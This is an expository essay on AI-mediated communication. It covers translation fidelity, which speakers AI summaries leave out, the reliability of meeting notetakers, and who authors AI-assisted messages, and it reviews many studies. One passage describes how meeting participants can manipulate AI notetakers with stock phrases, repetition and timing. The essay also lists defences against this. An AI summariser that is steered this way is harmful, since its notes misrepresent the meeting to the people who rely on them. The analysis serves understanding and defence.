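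The same model then graded the translations, and the pass rate is the share of questions it answered "yes". Of the four levels of fidelity, the semantic layer mostly covers facts, and the other two layers cover speech act and tone between them. No layer covers stance or commitment separately.

Pass rates fell from the first layer to the last in every target language. The table averages results over the ten setups and the different kinds of check.

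| Layer | Into Arabic | Into Bengali | Into Indonesian | Into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 70% | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| Pragmatic | 57% | 72% | 75% | 67% |
| Cultural-social | 51% | 68% | 66% | 56% |

These averages combine systems that performed very differently. Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro met about 90% of the criteria, while a small model called Tiny Aya met 44%. But all ten setups declined in the same order.

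The true decline is probably less steep than the table suggests. Native speakers checked about 3,500 of Gemini's verdicts and agreed with roughly three quarters. From their answers, Haznitrama and Oh estimate that Gemini marked translations into Bengali, Indonesian and Korean 12 to 19 points too low, with a larger correction for the pragmatic and cultural layers than for the semantic one. The native speakers' ratings are imperfect too. The researchers couldn't find people fluent in both languages of each pair, so the raters judged the translation without seeing the original, and a fluent Korean sentence can still misrepresent the Arabic it was translated from. The three dedicated systems were also at a disadvantage because they received only the line to translate, without a description of the setting, and had to guess how formal to be.

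In a smaller test with six-message conversations, the stronger language models met 92–94% of the checklist criteria, and their scores didn't fall as the conversation went on. They scored higher than on single lines, but a follow-up found that most of the improvement came from how the researchers generated the checklists for the longer conversations.

### What the interpreter's instructions change

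Haznitrama and Oh also varied the brief, the standing instructions that tell the model how to translate. They tested seven language models on about 1,090 difficult scenarios. The models met 36.4% of the criteria with a direct instruction and no context, and 40.3% with a description of the conversation. They met 49.0% with a longer brief that spelled out purpose, audience and register, and 51.3% with one that added notes on the two cultures.

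The 15-point gain is measured from the direct brief, which instructed the models to translate "directly and literally" and not to adapt tone or register. The models then lost points on the checklist for not making those adaptations. The gain therefore comes partly from removing a bad instruction and partly from giving good guidance. None of the four briefs was a simple request for a translation, which is presumably what most people write, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary user would gain.

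The gain also depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.3% to 75.2%, while Tiny Aya rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. Stronger models can carry out a subtle brief, so the deployer who writes it has more influence. The brief with cultural notes, for instance, encouraged the models to translate "liberally" and spell out what the speaker had left implicit.

### Why the usual scores miss these failures

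Developers mostly compare translation systems with automatic metrics. CometKiwi, a common one, is a model that predicts how people would rate a translation, using only the original sentence and its translation, so it has no information about who is speaking to whom, or why.

Haznitrama and Oh give an example from Indonesian in which someone tells a person called Zhiya that they can't change what happened in the past. The scene needed a warm tone, but Google Translate's Korean version was cold. It met only 2 of the 23 criteria on the checklist, yet its CometKiwi score of 0.895 was among the top quarter of results.

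They then compared four metrics with the checklist on Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations. Of the translations in each metric's top quarter, 10–12% met no more than 60% of the criteria. The reverse error was much more common, with 62–70% of the translations in each metric's bottom quarter meeting at least 90% of the criteria. A developer who tuned a product to these metrics would discard many translations that had adapted the wording successfully.

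The metrics detect broken translations, so they agree with the checklist fairly well when the comparison mixes weak and strong systems. When systems make few gross errors, the remaining problems are mostly with tone and purpose, and the metrics and the checklist barely agree on those. The checklist is itself an AI's judgment of what matters in a conversation, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove the metrics wrong, but another team found the same weakness in the metrics using a different method.

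### The drift towards a neutral style

That team was Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*. They wanted to know whether a polite message stays polite, and a rude one rude, when software translates it. They used texts that native speakers had rated for politeness, intimacy or formality, and trained a separate scoring model for each language. If *C*₁ scores style in the original language, *C*₂ scores it in the other language and *g*(*x*) is the translation of *x*, an ideal translation satisfies

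*C*₁(*x*) = *C*₂(*g*(*x*)).

Since no system manages this exactly, they calculated the correlation between the two scores over many texts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the politest originals became the politest translations, and so on down the scale. Google Translate did best of the six systems, averaging 0.58. Results were worst for translation into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

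Translations from English also clustered around neutral politeness, and almost none were very rude or very courteous. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of politeness scores was 0.20 for texts by native Japanese writers and 0.09 for translations into Japanese. For Chinese it fell from 0.20 to 0.13, and for Spanish from 0.23 to 0.17. A Japanese reader would therefore find it hard to tell whether an American writer was furious or delighted. Some of the narrowing could come from the scoring models, which were trained on native writing and might give unfamiliar phrasing a middling score.

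Havaldar and colleagues tested older systems, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the exact figures may no longer hold. They also found that the drift was partly avoidable. For politeness, telling the model to preserve the style raised the average correlation from 0.53 to 0.60, and showing it examples by native speakers with a matching style raised it to 0.70. The CometKiwi score went only from 0.78 to 0.77, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no reason to make these changes.

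### When changing the words keeps the meaning

Professional translators would object to any test that treats changed wording as damage. The German scholar Hans Vermeer argued in his skopos theory (from the Greek word for "aim") that a translation's purpose should decide how the translator works. A word-for-word translation can fail to serve that purpose for the new reader.

Workplace email between English and Japanese speakers illustrates the theory. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) describe an American manager who asks whether a report will be ready by five. An American who expects to miss the deadline might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal doubt with a phrase that literally means "It is possible". A literal translation would reverse the message and lead the manager to expect the report on time.

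Tenzer and colleagues had GPT-4.5 translate five emails by American employees into Japanese. In each email's situation, either side could lose face, such as when refusing or disagreeing with a superior. One prompt only asked for a translation, another added that the reader was a Japanese colleague, and a third explained the norms of Japanese business writing. The researchers coded the language of the translations, and 50 native speakers rated how suitable the tone was and how likely they would be to do what the email asked. Prompts tailored to the culture could make the translations fit it better. The study was small, with five emails and one model, but it used a plain translation request as a baseline, which the interpreter benchmark lacked.

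The translators' objection also applies to some of the evidence on editing. The amount of change can't by itself show that a revision is unfaithful, and the students' own light revisions are an imperfect basis for comparison because students don't always revise as much as a draft needs. Abdulhai and colleagues propose that a model should aim for the text the writer would have produced with enough time and effort, which is also a standard based on purpose. Claude Haiku's grammar edit fails that standard because it contradicts the student's conclusion, which no student would do with more time.

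But a translation's purpose is a reason for fidelity only when that purpose is the sender's. If a deployer instructs the interpreter to keep conversations pleasant, a translation that turns a refusal into a "maybe" serves the deployer's purpose well.

With that condition, a change of tone is faithful if it gives the recipient the same idea of what the sender wants, how firmly she wants it and how she feels about it as the original would give a reader who shares her language and customs. Suppose the tenant's landlord is Japanese, and the software translates "I want this fixed by Friday" with an honorific and an apology for the trouble. The added courtesy keeps her meaning if he still understands that Friday is a deadline, and a blunt literal version might have turned a firm request into an insult. But if he thinks she is merely hoping for Friday, the translation has lost the firmness of her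 request, even if it sounds natural.

By the same rule, a faithful translation of an insult is insulting. An interpreter that softens it hides how angry the sender is, which may be the most important thing for the recipient to know. The sender can choose a gentler tone, as the tenant does when she presses "friendlier", and the added warmth is then not a fault in the tool. But she hasn't asked it to change the date, how certain she is or her opinion of the repair firm, and her demand should still be a demand: "Could you please get this fixed by Friday? I do need it working by then."

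The hardest cases are those where the intermediary has to guess what the speaker meant. If the Japanese colleague meant that the report might be ready, a translation that amounts to "probably not" invents a refusal. A human interpreter could ask him. Software could also ask, or it could pass on the literal phrase with a note in brackets, as the culturally informed brief in the interpreter benchmark allowed. But even a note can go too far, because someone who answers "It is possible" may want to leave the matter open, and a vague translation would be faithful to that.

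## Who is heard in a summary

A rewrite can keep everything the sender said, so the tenant can call it a fault when her deadline disappears. A summary has to leave things out, so the speakers can object only to the choice of what to leave out. That choice determines whose words are included and who gets the credit or blame for them.

Suppose the landlord holds a meeting about the boiler, and five people speak in this order:

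1. The landlord proposes a new boiler in May and a rent increase to pay for it.
2. Omar, from the ground floor, accepts both.
3. The tenant wants the boiler but rejects the increase.
4. Ruth, from the top floor, mentions that she smelled gas on the stairs on Tuesday.
5. The letting agent says she may have two quotes by Friday.

An automatic summary might read: "The landlord proposed a new boiler and a rent increase. Omar agreed. The agent may have quotes by Friday." All of that is true, but it leaves out the tenant and Ruth. Another version might say that the residents accepted the increase, which attributes to the tenant a view she rejected.

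One such omission could be chance, but inclusion bias is the systematic omission of some speakers or positions, so you can see it only across many summaries. Omission is also harder to catch than misrepresentation. The tenant will notice the false agreement if she reads the notes, but someone who missed the meeting has no reason to suspect that Ruth spoke at all.

### Fifty debates in the European Parliament

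Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured both faults in summaries of 50 debates (1,242 speeches) from 2005 and 2006. Five models wrote the summaries: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the small open models Phi-4 from Microsoft and Gemma 3 from Google. Each model summarised every debate twice, once from the official English translation and once from the original mix of languages.

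Standard scores compare a whole summary with the whole transcript, and they barely change when the summary swaps two speakers' opinions. The researchers show this with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's views scored 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62.

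They therefore gave another model, Qwen3, only the summary, had it reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared each reconstruction with that person's actual speech. Scored this way, the reversed summary fell to 0.50 and the paraphrase got 0.56. The score combines two measures, the share of a speech that appears in the reconstruction, which measures omission, and the share of the reconstruction that the speech supports, which measures misrepresentation. Three people checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them correct.

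To measure the effect of speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores:

logit(*μ*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x* + *β*₂*x*²

Here *x* is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and *μ* is the expected score. The logit, ln(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)), keeps *μ* between 0 and 1. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients were −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311, which give expected scores of 0.46 at the start of a debate and 0.17 in the middle. The table shows the same calculation for all five models, for summaries written in one step and for summaries written after sorting the material by theme.

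| Model | One step: start / middle / end | By theme: start / middle / end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

In one-step summaries, the Claude models favoured people who spoke early, while the two small models favoured those who spoke last and left out many who spoke in the middle. GPT-5 came closest to treating everyone alike. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

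Cunningham and colleagues found that instructing models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to the order effect in any model. This is probably because the models still had to write from one long text, and language models tend to make poor use of the middle of a long input. With GPT-5, the instruction lowered the expected score in the middle of a debate from 0.42 to 0.28. The paper doesn't explain this drop, but perhaps a summary that gives each of 25 speeches a line has little room for what any of them contained.

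Changing the procedure helped. The model first summarised each speech separately, under fixed headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, so no speech was in the middle of a longer text. It then either merged these summaries directly or, in a longer version, first combined all the positions, all the arguments and so on, and merged the results.

The paper recommends the approach in general, but its coefficients support only the longer version. Direct merging did not significantly change the order effect in the Claude models, and in Phi-4 it raised the last speaker's expected score from 0.19 to 0.55 while leaving the middle at 0.08. Models presumably neglect the middle of a list of 25 short summaries too. Sorting by theme evened out the scores, partly by lowering those of speakers who had done well before, as the Claude models' scores for opening speakers show. *MODS* (2025), which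 describes a system for summarising documents that disagree, also reports better coverage when the system questions each source separately, so that none can dominate.

Language mattered less than speaking order. Speeches scored lower when their language had fewer Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much of that language the models had seen in training. These speeches scored lower even when the model worked from the official English translation, so the summariser can't be the whole cause. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that content is lost in the Parliament's own translations, which often pass through a third language. Their scoring tool is also weaker in small languages, which could explain some of the gap.

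Most of the models also favoured left-of-centre parties, the Claude models most clearly. This was mainly because the summaries left out less of what those parties' speakers said, and misrepresentation explained little of the difference. In Phi-4's summaries the gap appeared only after sorting by theme, because the one-step summaries had left out too many people from every party. The analysis accounted for speaking order but not for the length or content of speeches, so left-of-centre speakers may have benefited partly from how they argued.

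Evidence from public consultations is consistent with this. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. The models under-represented minority views, and the order of the opinions again affected the result. A model trained on 3,600 human ratings scored the summaries. Its scores correlated moderately with people's (about 0.48), so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size.

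### Minutes of ordinary meetings

Software makes more mistakes with meetings where colleagues interrupt each other and change the subject than with parliamentary sessions, where members take turns and give their names. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models, acting as meeting assistants, questions about 20 transcripts. The strongest, GPT-5.2-chat, gave an unfaithful or incomplete answer to 7.0% of questions about product-design meetings and 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions. Its rate across all the transcripts was 5.2%, compared with 15.3% for the weakest, GPT-4.1-mini.

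An ordinary user would see fewer errors than that, because the Microsoft researchers used software that learned which kinds of question caused failures and asked more of them. When the software chose question types at random on five of the transcripts, the failure rate dropped from 7.1% to 2.9%.

The kinds of error matter more here than the rate. Overconfident paraphrase made up 27.3% of the failures, unjustified quantities 16.9%, and statements credited to the wrong speaker 16.0%. GPT-5.2-chat's distinctive fault was inventing action items. In the boiler meeting, an overconfident paraphrase would turn the agent's "may" into a promise of quotes by Friday, and an invented action item could make Omar responsible for calling the gas company.

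Otter.ai, which sells an AI notetaker, studied how often automatic notes assign a task to the right person. For the study, *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), it generated 570 hours of artificial meetings at 160 imaginary organisations, so it knew the correct answer in every case. From the audio alone, a system built on OpenAI models named the right person for 48.5% of tasks, and one built on Google's Gemini did so for 6.9%, probably because it had little to help it match names to voices. With voice samples, slides and emails, the figures rose to 69.0% and 63.0%, which still left about a third of tasks without the right name. Results could differ in real meetings, but few workplaces will give their software more background than that.

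Some of these errors arise in the summarising itself. According to *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025), a summariser may use nearly the same words for several people who spoke on the same topic, and may complete an interrupted sentence with what other people said. The summary could then complete the tenant's "I want the boiler, but—" with Omar's acceptance of the rent. But a language model can also compensate for some errors in the transcript, including wrong speaker labels, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025).

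### Speaking for the summariser

People may change what they say when they know that software will summarise it. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that doctors with AI scribes describe aloud where a patient is pointing so that the detail reaches the note.

Some participants may word their remarks to sway an AI summary in their favour. *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (Evron and Schneier, 2025) calls this "AI summarization optimization", by analogy with the tricks that push a website up the search results. A participant uses phrases such as "key takeaway" that match the headings in the notes, repeats the point, and makes it early or when the topic changes. A landlord might say, "The key outcome today is that we're aligned on the rent." Nobody present would find this persuasive, but a summariser might well include it.

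Evron and Schneier argue from research on what summarisers favour, not from observations of people doing this in meetings, so how common it is remains unknown. The parliamentary results also suggest that timing is an unreliable trick. Speaking first would have helped with the Claude models, but speaking last would have been better with Phi-4 and Gemma 3, and few participants know which model is taking the notes. Evron and Schneier's list of defences includes discounting repetition and stock phrases, which seems sensible, and weighting what people say by their role, which would favour the landlord in the boiler meeting.

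Being recorded may also make people say less. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) cites qualitative studies in which recording had a "chilling" effect, but it relies mostly on related research, such as work on the strain of seeing oneself on screen. Read AI, a notetaker company, claims the opposite. The Persistent's *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More* reports that the company analysed 159,870 meetings with a notetaker and found that women contributed about 9% more than men, whereas other studies have found them speaking 25% less. Those studies covered different people in different meetings, so the comparison can't show that the notetaker caused the difference. A fair test would follow the same teams with and without a notetaker.

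Unequal speaking time matters because a faithful summary will reproduce it. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, tried to correct it in the meetings themselves. Their AI agent collected participants' complaints in private and passed them on anonymously before the next meeting. Speaking times became more balanced in a laboratory study of 28 people. At a small consulting firm, where hierarchy complicated its use, staff used the agent for private reflection instead of sending each other feedback.

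### Who controls the record

Control over meeting notes was a source of power before AI. In *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, Rowe (2026) recalls learning that whoever writes and circulates the notes controls the account of what the group decided, and argues that AI scribes have automated that power. It now belongs mainly to whoever turns the software on. The other participants often have no say in whether it is used. In *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?*, the AI ethicist Aubrey Blanche (2026) writes that people rarely ask for her consent.

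The person who starts a notetaker can also lose control of what it records. Fortune (2026) describes assistants that stayed in a call after their owners left, recorded the gossip that followed and emailed the transcript to the whole team. The software company may also have access. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* that some companies resell data from their notetakers or train models on confidential transcripts.

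People need access and time to correct the record. *MeetMap* (2025) describes Otter's software as providing an editable transcript and letting users click from a point in the summary to the passage behind it. That helps the tenant disprove a false agreement. It helps Ruth less, because a remark missing from the summary has no link to click. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* proposes letting participants correct the software by speaking to it during the meeting, while everyone still remembers who said what.

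In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products such as a dog leash, in varying order. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first, and many participants underestimated that influence. Reading the original reviews afterwards could still change their minds. If meetings work similarly, a colleague who missed the meeting and reads the notes first needs to see the tenant's own words, because a later correction to the summary may not be enough.

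### Is equal space fair?

One standard would give every speaker the same space, so Ruth would get a fifth of the summary for a single sentence. A proportional rule would divide the space by speaking time, and she would get almost none because the landlord spoke for ten minutes. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) described both rules for summaries of social media posts without ranking them. Both rules give the same result when each side contributes an equal amount. In one example from *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), left, centre and right each supplied a third of the news coverage, and a summary that gave them 11%, 33% and 56% failed both rules.

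The proportional rule also rewards repetition. If the landlord took ten minutes because he made his argument four times, one sentence can cover it. For this reason, *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) proposes checking whether a summary is equally likely to cover what each group said, however much space that takes. This suits Ruth, whose whole contribution fits in one line. But the measure doesn't account for importance, so it would protect a remark about the weather as much as one about gas.

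Giving each position equal space has a different flaw, because it hides how many people hold each one. If 30 residents accepted the increase and one refused, a sentence for each side would suggest an even split. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI summaries made readers see polarised online discussions as balanced. Including the numbers would correct that impression, but in the same experiment, readers who saw the percentages moved towards the majority view.

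Equal space is therefore a poor general rule when contributions differ in relevance. A summary should at least state each distinct position on the matter being decided once, under the right name, and indicate roughly how much support it has. Beyond that, it can allocate space by relevance and leave out small talk. Someone still has to judge what is relevant, and if a landlord tells the software to "list decisions only", the notes will omit the tenant's objection and the smell of gas. But relevance can't excuse every omission, since Ruth's warning is just as urgent even though she spoke fourth.

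## Who counts as the author of an assisted message

After the plumber repairs the boiler, the landlord wants to apologise to the tenant. He types "say sorry about the heating" into an email assistant and sends the result without reading it. She receives: "I'm truly sorry about the cold nights. I should have acted when you first wrote. I'll take £200 off next month's rent."

Ruth, who lives on the top floor, is still trying to get someone to look into the gas smell. English is her second language. She drafts, "Since Tuesday I smell gas on the stairs. I have called two times and nobody is coming." A grammar tool changes this to "I have smelled gas on the stairs since Tuesday. I have called twice and nobody has come." She checks the new version and sends it.

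Whether the landlord and Ruth authored these messages depends on what "author" means. The word has at least four senses, and a person who writes with AI help can be an author in some senses but not others.

| Sense | The landlord's apology | Ruth's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: who produced the words | The assistant | Ruth, apart from a few corrections |
| Intention: whose meaning the words carry | His in outline only; he never decided to offer £200 | Ruth's |
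| Ownership: who feels the message is theirs | Probably not the landlord | Probably Ruth |
| Responsibility: who answers for it | The landlord | Ruth |

The landlord is responsible for an offer he never decided to make. "The AI wrote it" is a weak excuse for refusing to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a psychological model in which blame for something unintended depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. The landlord could have prevented the offer by reading three sentences before he sent them.

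The £200 is worth the same to the tenant whoever worded the offer. But "I should have acted when you first wrote" matters to her only if the sender believes it, and he doesn't know he sent it. If he had read the draft and agreed with it, the admission would be his even though the assistant wrote it.

Recipients seem to care about the wording as well. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, had people read an apology from a fictional friend after a neighbourhood event went badly. Readers rated his warmth at 5.83 out of 7, but only 4.75 when a label said that AI had helped to write the apology. Few attributed his use of AI to bad character. Most thought he had needed help finding the words, so the apology became weaker evidence of how he felt.

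Ruth is the author of her complaint in all four senses, but even her correction changed what it could mean. "Nobody is coming" could mean that no one is on the way, whereas "nobody has come" only reports the past. She has to know English fairly well to notice the difference, so the writers who most need a grammar tool are the least able to check its changes.

### How much of the writer's style survives

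It is hard to tell afterwards who wrote which words. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that detection tools perform poorly when short passages by a person and an AI alternate, or when the person has edited the AI's sentences.

Another approach is to look for traces of the writer. An idiolect is the set of habits of wording, rhythm and punctuation that distinguish one writer from others. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how much of it an AI rewrite removes. They trained software to recognise each writer from original texts, then tested it on other texts by the same people, before and after rewriting. If *A* is the share of texts that the software assigns to the right person, the idiolect erasure rate is

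*A*(*x*) − *A*(*g*(*x*)),

where *x* and *g*(*x*) are again the originals and the rewrites.

One study used 200 posts by 50 bloggers, all from before generative AI. LUAR, a neural network built to recognise authors, correctly identified who wrote 81.5% of them (163 posts). After an AI model rewrote the posts for clarity and professionalism, LUAR identified only 15.0% (30 posts). That was still well above the 2% (four posts) expected from random guessing, but LUAR had lost about five-sixths of its advantage over chance.

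Malik and Awan repeated the test on work emails and news articles, and with a simpler model that relies on short sequences of letters and words.

| Texts | Chance | LUAR, before and after | Simpler model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 writers | 2% | 81.5%, 15.0% | 81.0%, 42.5% |
| Work email, 20 writers | 5% | 71.3%, 18.8% | 93.8%, 65.0% |
| News, 25 writers | 4% | 71.0%, 70.0% | 91.0%, 81.0% |

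LUAR's one-point loss on news was not statistically significant. Each journalist covered a fixed subject, so LUAR could still identify the writer from the topic. The simpler model also kept much more of its accuracy on blogs and email, so the 66.5 points depend on the recognition software as well as on the rewrite.

Grammar correction did much less damage. A conventional corrector, which doesn't generate new text, lowered LUAR's score on the blogs by 15 points. Ruth's complaint would probably keep most of her style after grammar correction, but a "professional" rewrite might remove it.

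Asking the AI to preserve the author's voice reduced the simpler model's losses but left most of LUAR's. The instruction may conflict with the request to improve the text, since an editor would tidy up an odd rhythm or a stray dash that is part of a person's voice. The main rewriting model was also very small. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash removed nearly as much from the blogs in ordinary heavy rewrites (58.5 and 60.5 points), but stronger current models may be better at keeping a voice when asked.

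With eight original posts from each of 20 bloggers, LUAR identified everyone. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off near 50%, even as more were added. But LUAR had learned each person's style only from original writing. If the tenant rewrote every email with the same tool, software trained on those rewrites might recognise her by new habits.

Malik and Awan tested whether machines could still recognise the writer, but not whether friends could. A friend also knows what the tenant cares about, which jokes she makes and how long her heating has been off. The news result suggests that such content can identify someone after the style has gone. A friend might also notice a sudden change of style, which LUAR can't flag because it always assigns a text to one of the known writers.

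### Feeling like the author

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), an early experiment on AI text, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI draft, chose one of three AI drafts, and received one they had no say in. Most felt that the AI-written cards belonged to the AI, and editing or choosing made no significant difference.

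Participants still signed the cards. When they posted them on a website, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author for each of the three AI methods. One argued that AI "is really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". That defence relies on the writer's intention, but the writers had little here because nobody had told the AI what to say about the trip. The cards also weren't sent to real friends, so participants risked nothing by signing them.

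Later work also found a loss of ownership in more realistic writing. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter, in varying order, with AI suggesting one sentence at a time. On a seven-point scale, people's sense of ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email. Some of that gap may come from the type of document, because nobody wrote a proposal or cover letter without AI.

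In a cleaner comparison within the study, half the participants got suggestions based on a short sample of their own writing. Their ownership was about 0.43 points higher than the other half's, and they used more of the AI's text. The postcard experiment had found no such benefit, but it had only about 15 people in each group and told all of them that the AI had learned their style.

Effort seems to affect ownership too. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they wrote longer prompts. The type of text may also matter. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites research in which people felt more ownership of AI-generated emails than of poems. The landlord, who typed five words for a routine email, might not feel that the message is his, and might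 not mind.

People mind a rewrite more when the text is about themselves. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a stressful experience, and had GPT-4o recast each account more constructively. Participants' sense of ownership fell by 1.93 points on a five-point scale. They found the new version less true to their current selves but closer to the people they wanted to be. One complained that it smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". These texts were private, and the tool was meant to change the writers' outlook, so a tone edit to an email would probably reduce the sense of ownership less.

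### Blaming the AI when a conversation fails

Zhang and colleagues worry that people who feel less ownership of a text will also feel less responsible for it. The older evidence on responsibility is about how people judge the person they are talking to.

Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found that the AI instead took blame that would otherwise fall on a person. They had students exchange phone messages with a partner to agree which five of nine people should get places in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and, in half the conversations, refused to agree. Some pairs used WhatsApp, and others used Google's Allo, which suggested replies.

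After a failed conversation, students on WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility, while students on Allo gave theirs 64.0%. The shares had to add up to 100%, and the AI received about 16% on average. The students' own share didn't fall, so they weren't using the AI to excuse themselves. After a successful conversation, the AI got almost no credit.

The partner never used a suggested reply, so the students may have been excusing him because of help he never had. They may also have been thinking of the suggestions on their own screens. A more serious weakness is that only the Allo group could assign responsibility to an AI, so some of the shift could come from the extra line on the form. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* is designed to examine that kind of effect in legal cases by comparing how mock jurors divide fault when the AI is on the list and after it is removed.

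Khadpe and colleagues present their label experiments as support for the crumple zone, but the support is weak. When the friend's message blamed the reader, the AI label raised the friend's warmth score only from 4.08 to 4.22, which was not a significant difference. The experiments also measured the friend's character, which isn't the same as responsibility for a failed conversation.

Moral blame also differs from the duty to put things right. If the landlord withdraws his £200 offer, the tenant may partly blame the assistant, which would protect his reputation but wouldn't reduce her rent. She can't collect the money from the assistant, and the company behind it promised her nothing.

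### Whose honest writing looks artificial

People can also lose credit for words they wrote themselves. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed US adults press releases under the names and photos of fictional freelancers. People had written all the releases, but the researchers added wordy sentences and rare words to half of them to make them sound more like AI.

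Participants suspected AI in 42.2% of the texts under men's names and 35.3% of the texts under women's names, and the gap came from the versions that sounded like AI. They suspected Black and white freelancers at similar rates. They suspected AI in 42.0% of the texts under East Asian names and 35.1% of the texts under white American names, but that difference was no longer significant once the analysis included writing style.

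For every group of freelancers, participants were less willing to hire when they suspected that AI had written the text. They rated their likelihood of hiring a freelancer at about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they were sure AI had. This doesn't prove that suspicion made them less willing to hire, since participants who disliked a text may have concluded that AI wrote it.

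Detection software can also mistake human writing for AI output. In a 2023 test, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by Chinese students, against 5.1% of essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors flag predictable wording, and learners with a small vocabulary tend to write predictably. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias of this kind in Czech. Learners' grammar mistakes made their Czech less predictable, which outweighed the effect of a smaller vocabulary.

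By that logic, correcting Ruth's mistakes could make her writing look more like a machine's, even if a person corrected them. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested this with 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers and the versions that professional editors had corrected. On texts from before ChatGPT, editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Across all 13 detectors, the rate for unedited manuscripts ranged from 0% to 100%, so a flag from an unnamed detector is very weak evidence that a machine wrote the text. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show which group fares worse.

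Autistic writers also report being falsely accused of using AI. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) recount the case of a professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails. They also ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a 2019 AI detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, posting in an autism forum is only a rough sign that someone is autistic, and the detector is obsolete.

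### Drifting towards a Western style

AI help can also make someone sound as if they come from somewhere else. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote it. The American participants also gained more in efficiency, presumably because the suggestions needed less correction.

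Later studies support part of this. Malik and Awan found that rewriting made different people's texts harder to tell apart, and Sourati and colleagues measured a similar loss of variety. Neither result shows that the shared style is Western.

The drift affects a writer's intention as well as the wording. Ruth is still making her own point when she accepts a correction to a verb. But if an Indian writer describing a festival accepts a suggestion that explains it to outsiders, the text addresses a different reader, one the writer may not have chosen.

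### Reasons to want a weaker signature

Some writers would be glad to lose their distinctive writing style. Suppose the tenant wants to report the building's faults to the council anonymously, and the landlord has two years of her emails to compare with the complaint. A heavy rewrite would make that comparison less reliable, though it would offer the same protection to someone sending anonymous threats. The rewrite wouldn't hide facts that only she knew, and with five people in the building, the landlord might still guess who wrote it. The company that runs the tool may also keep her original.

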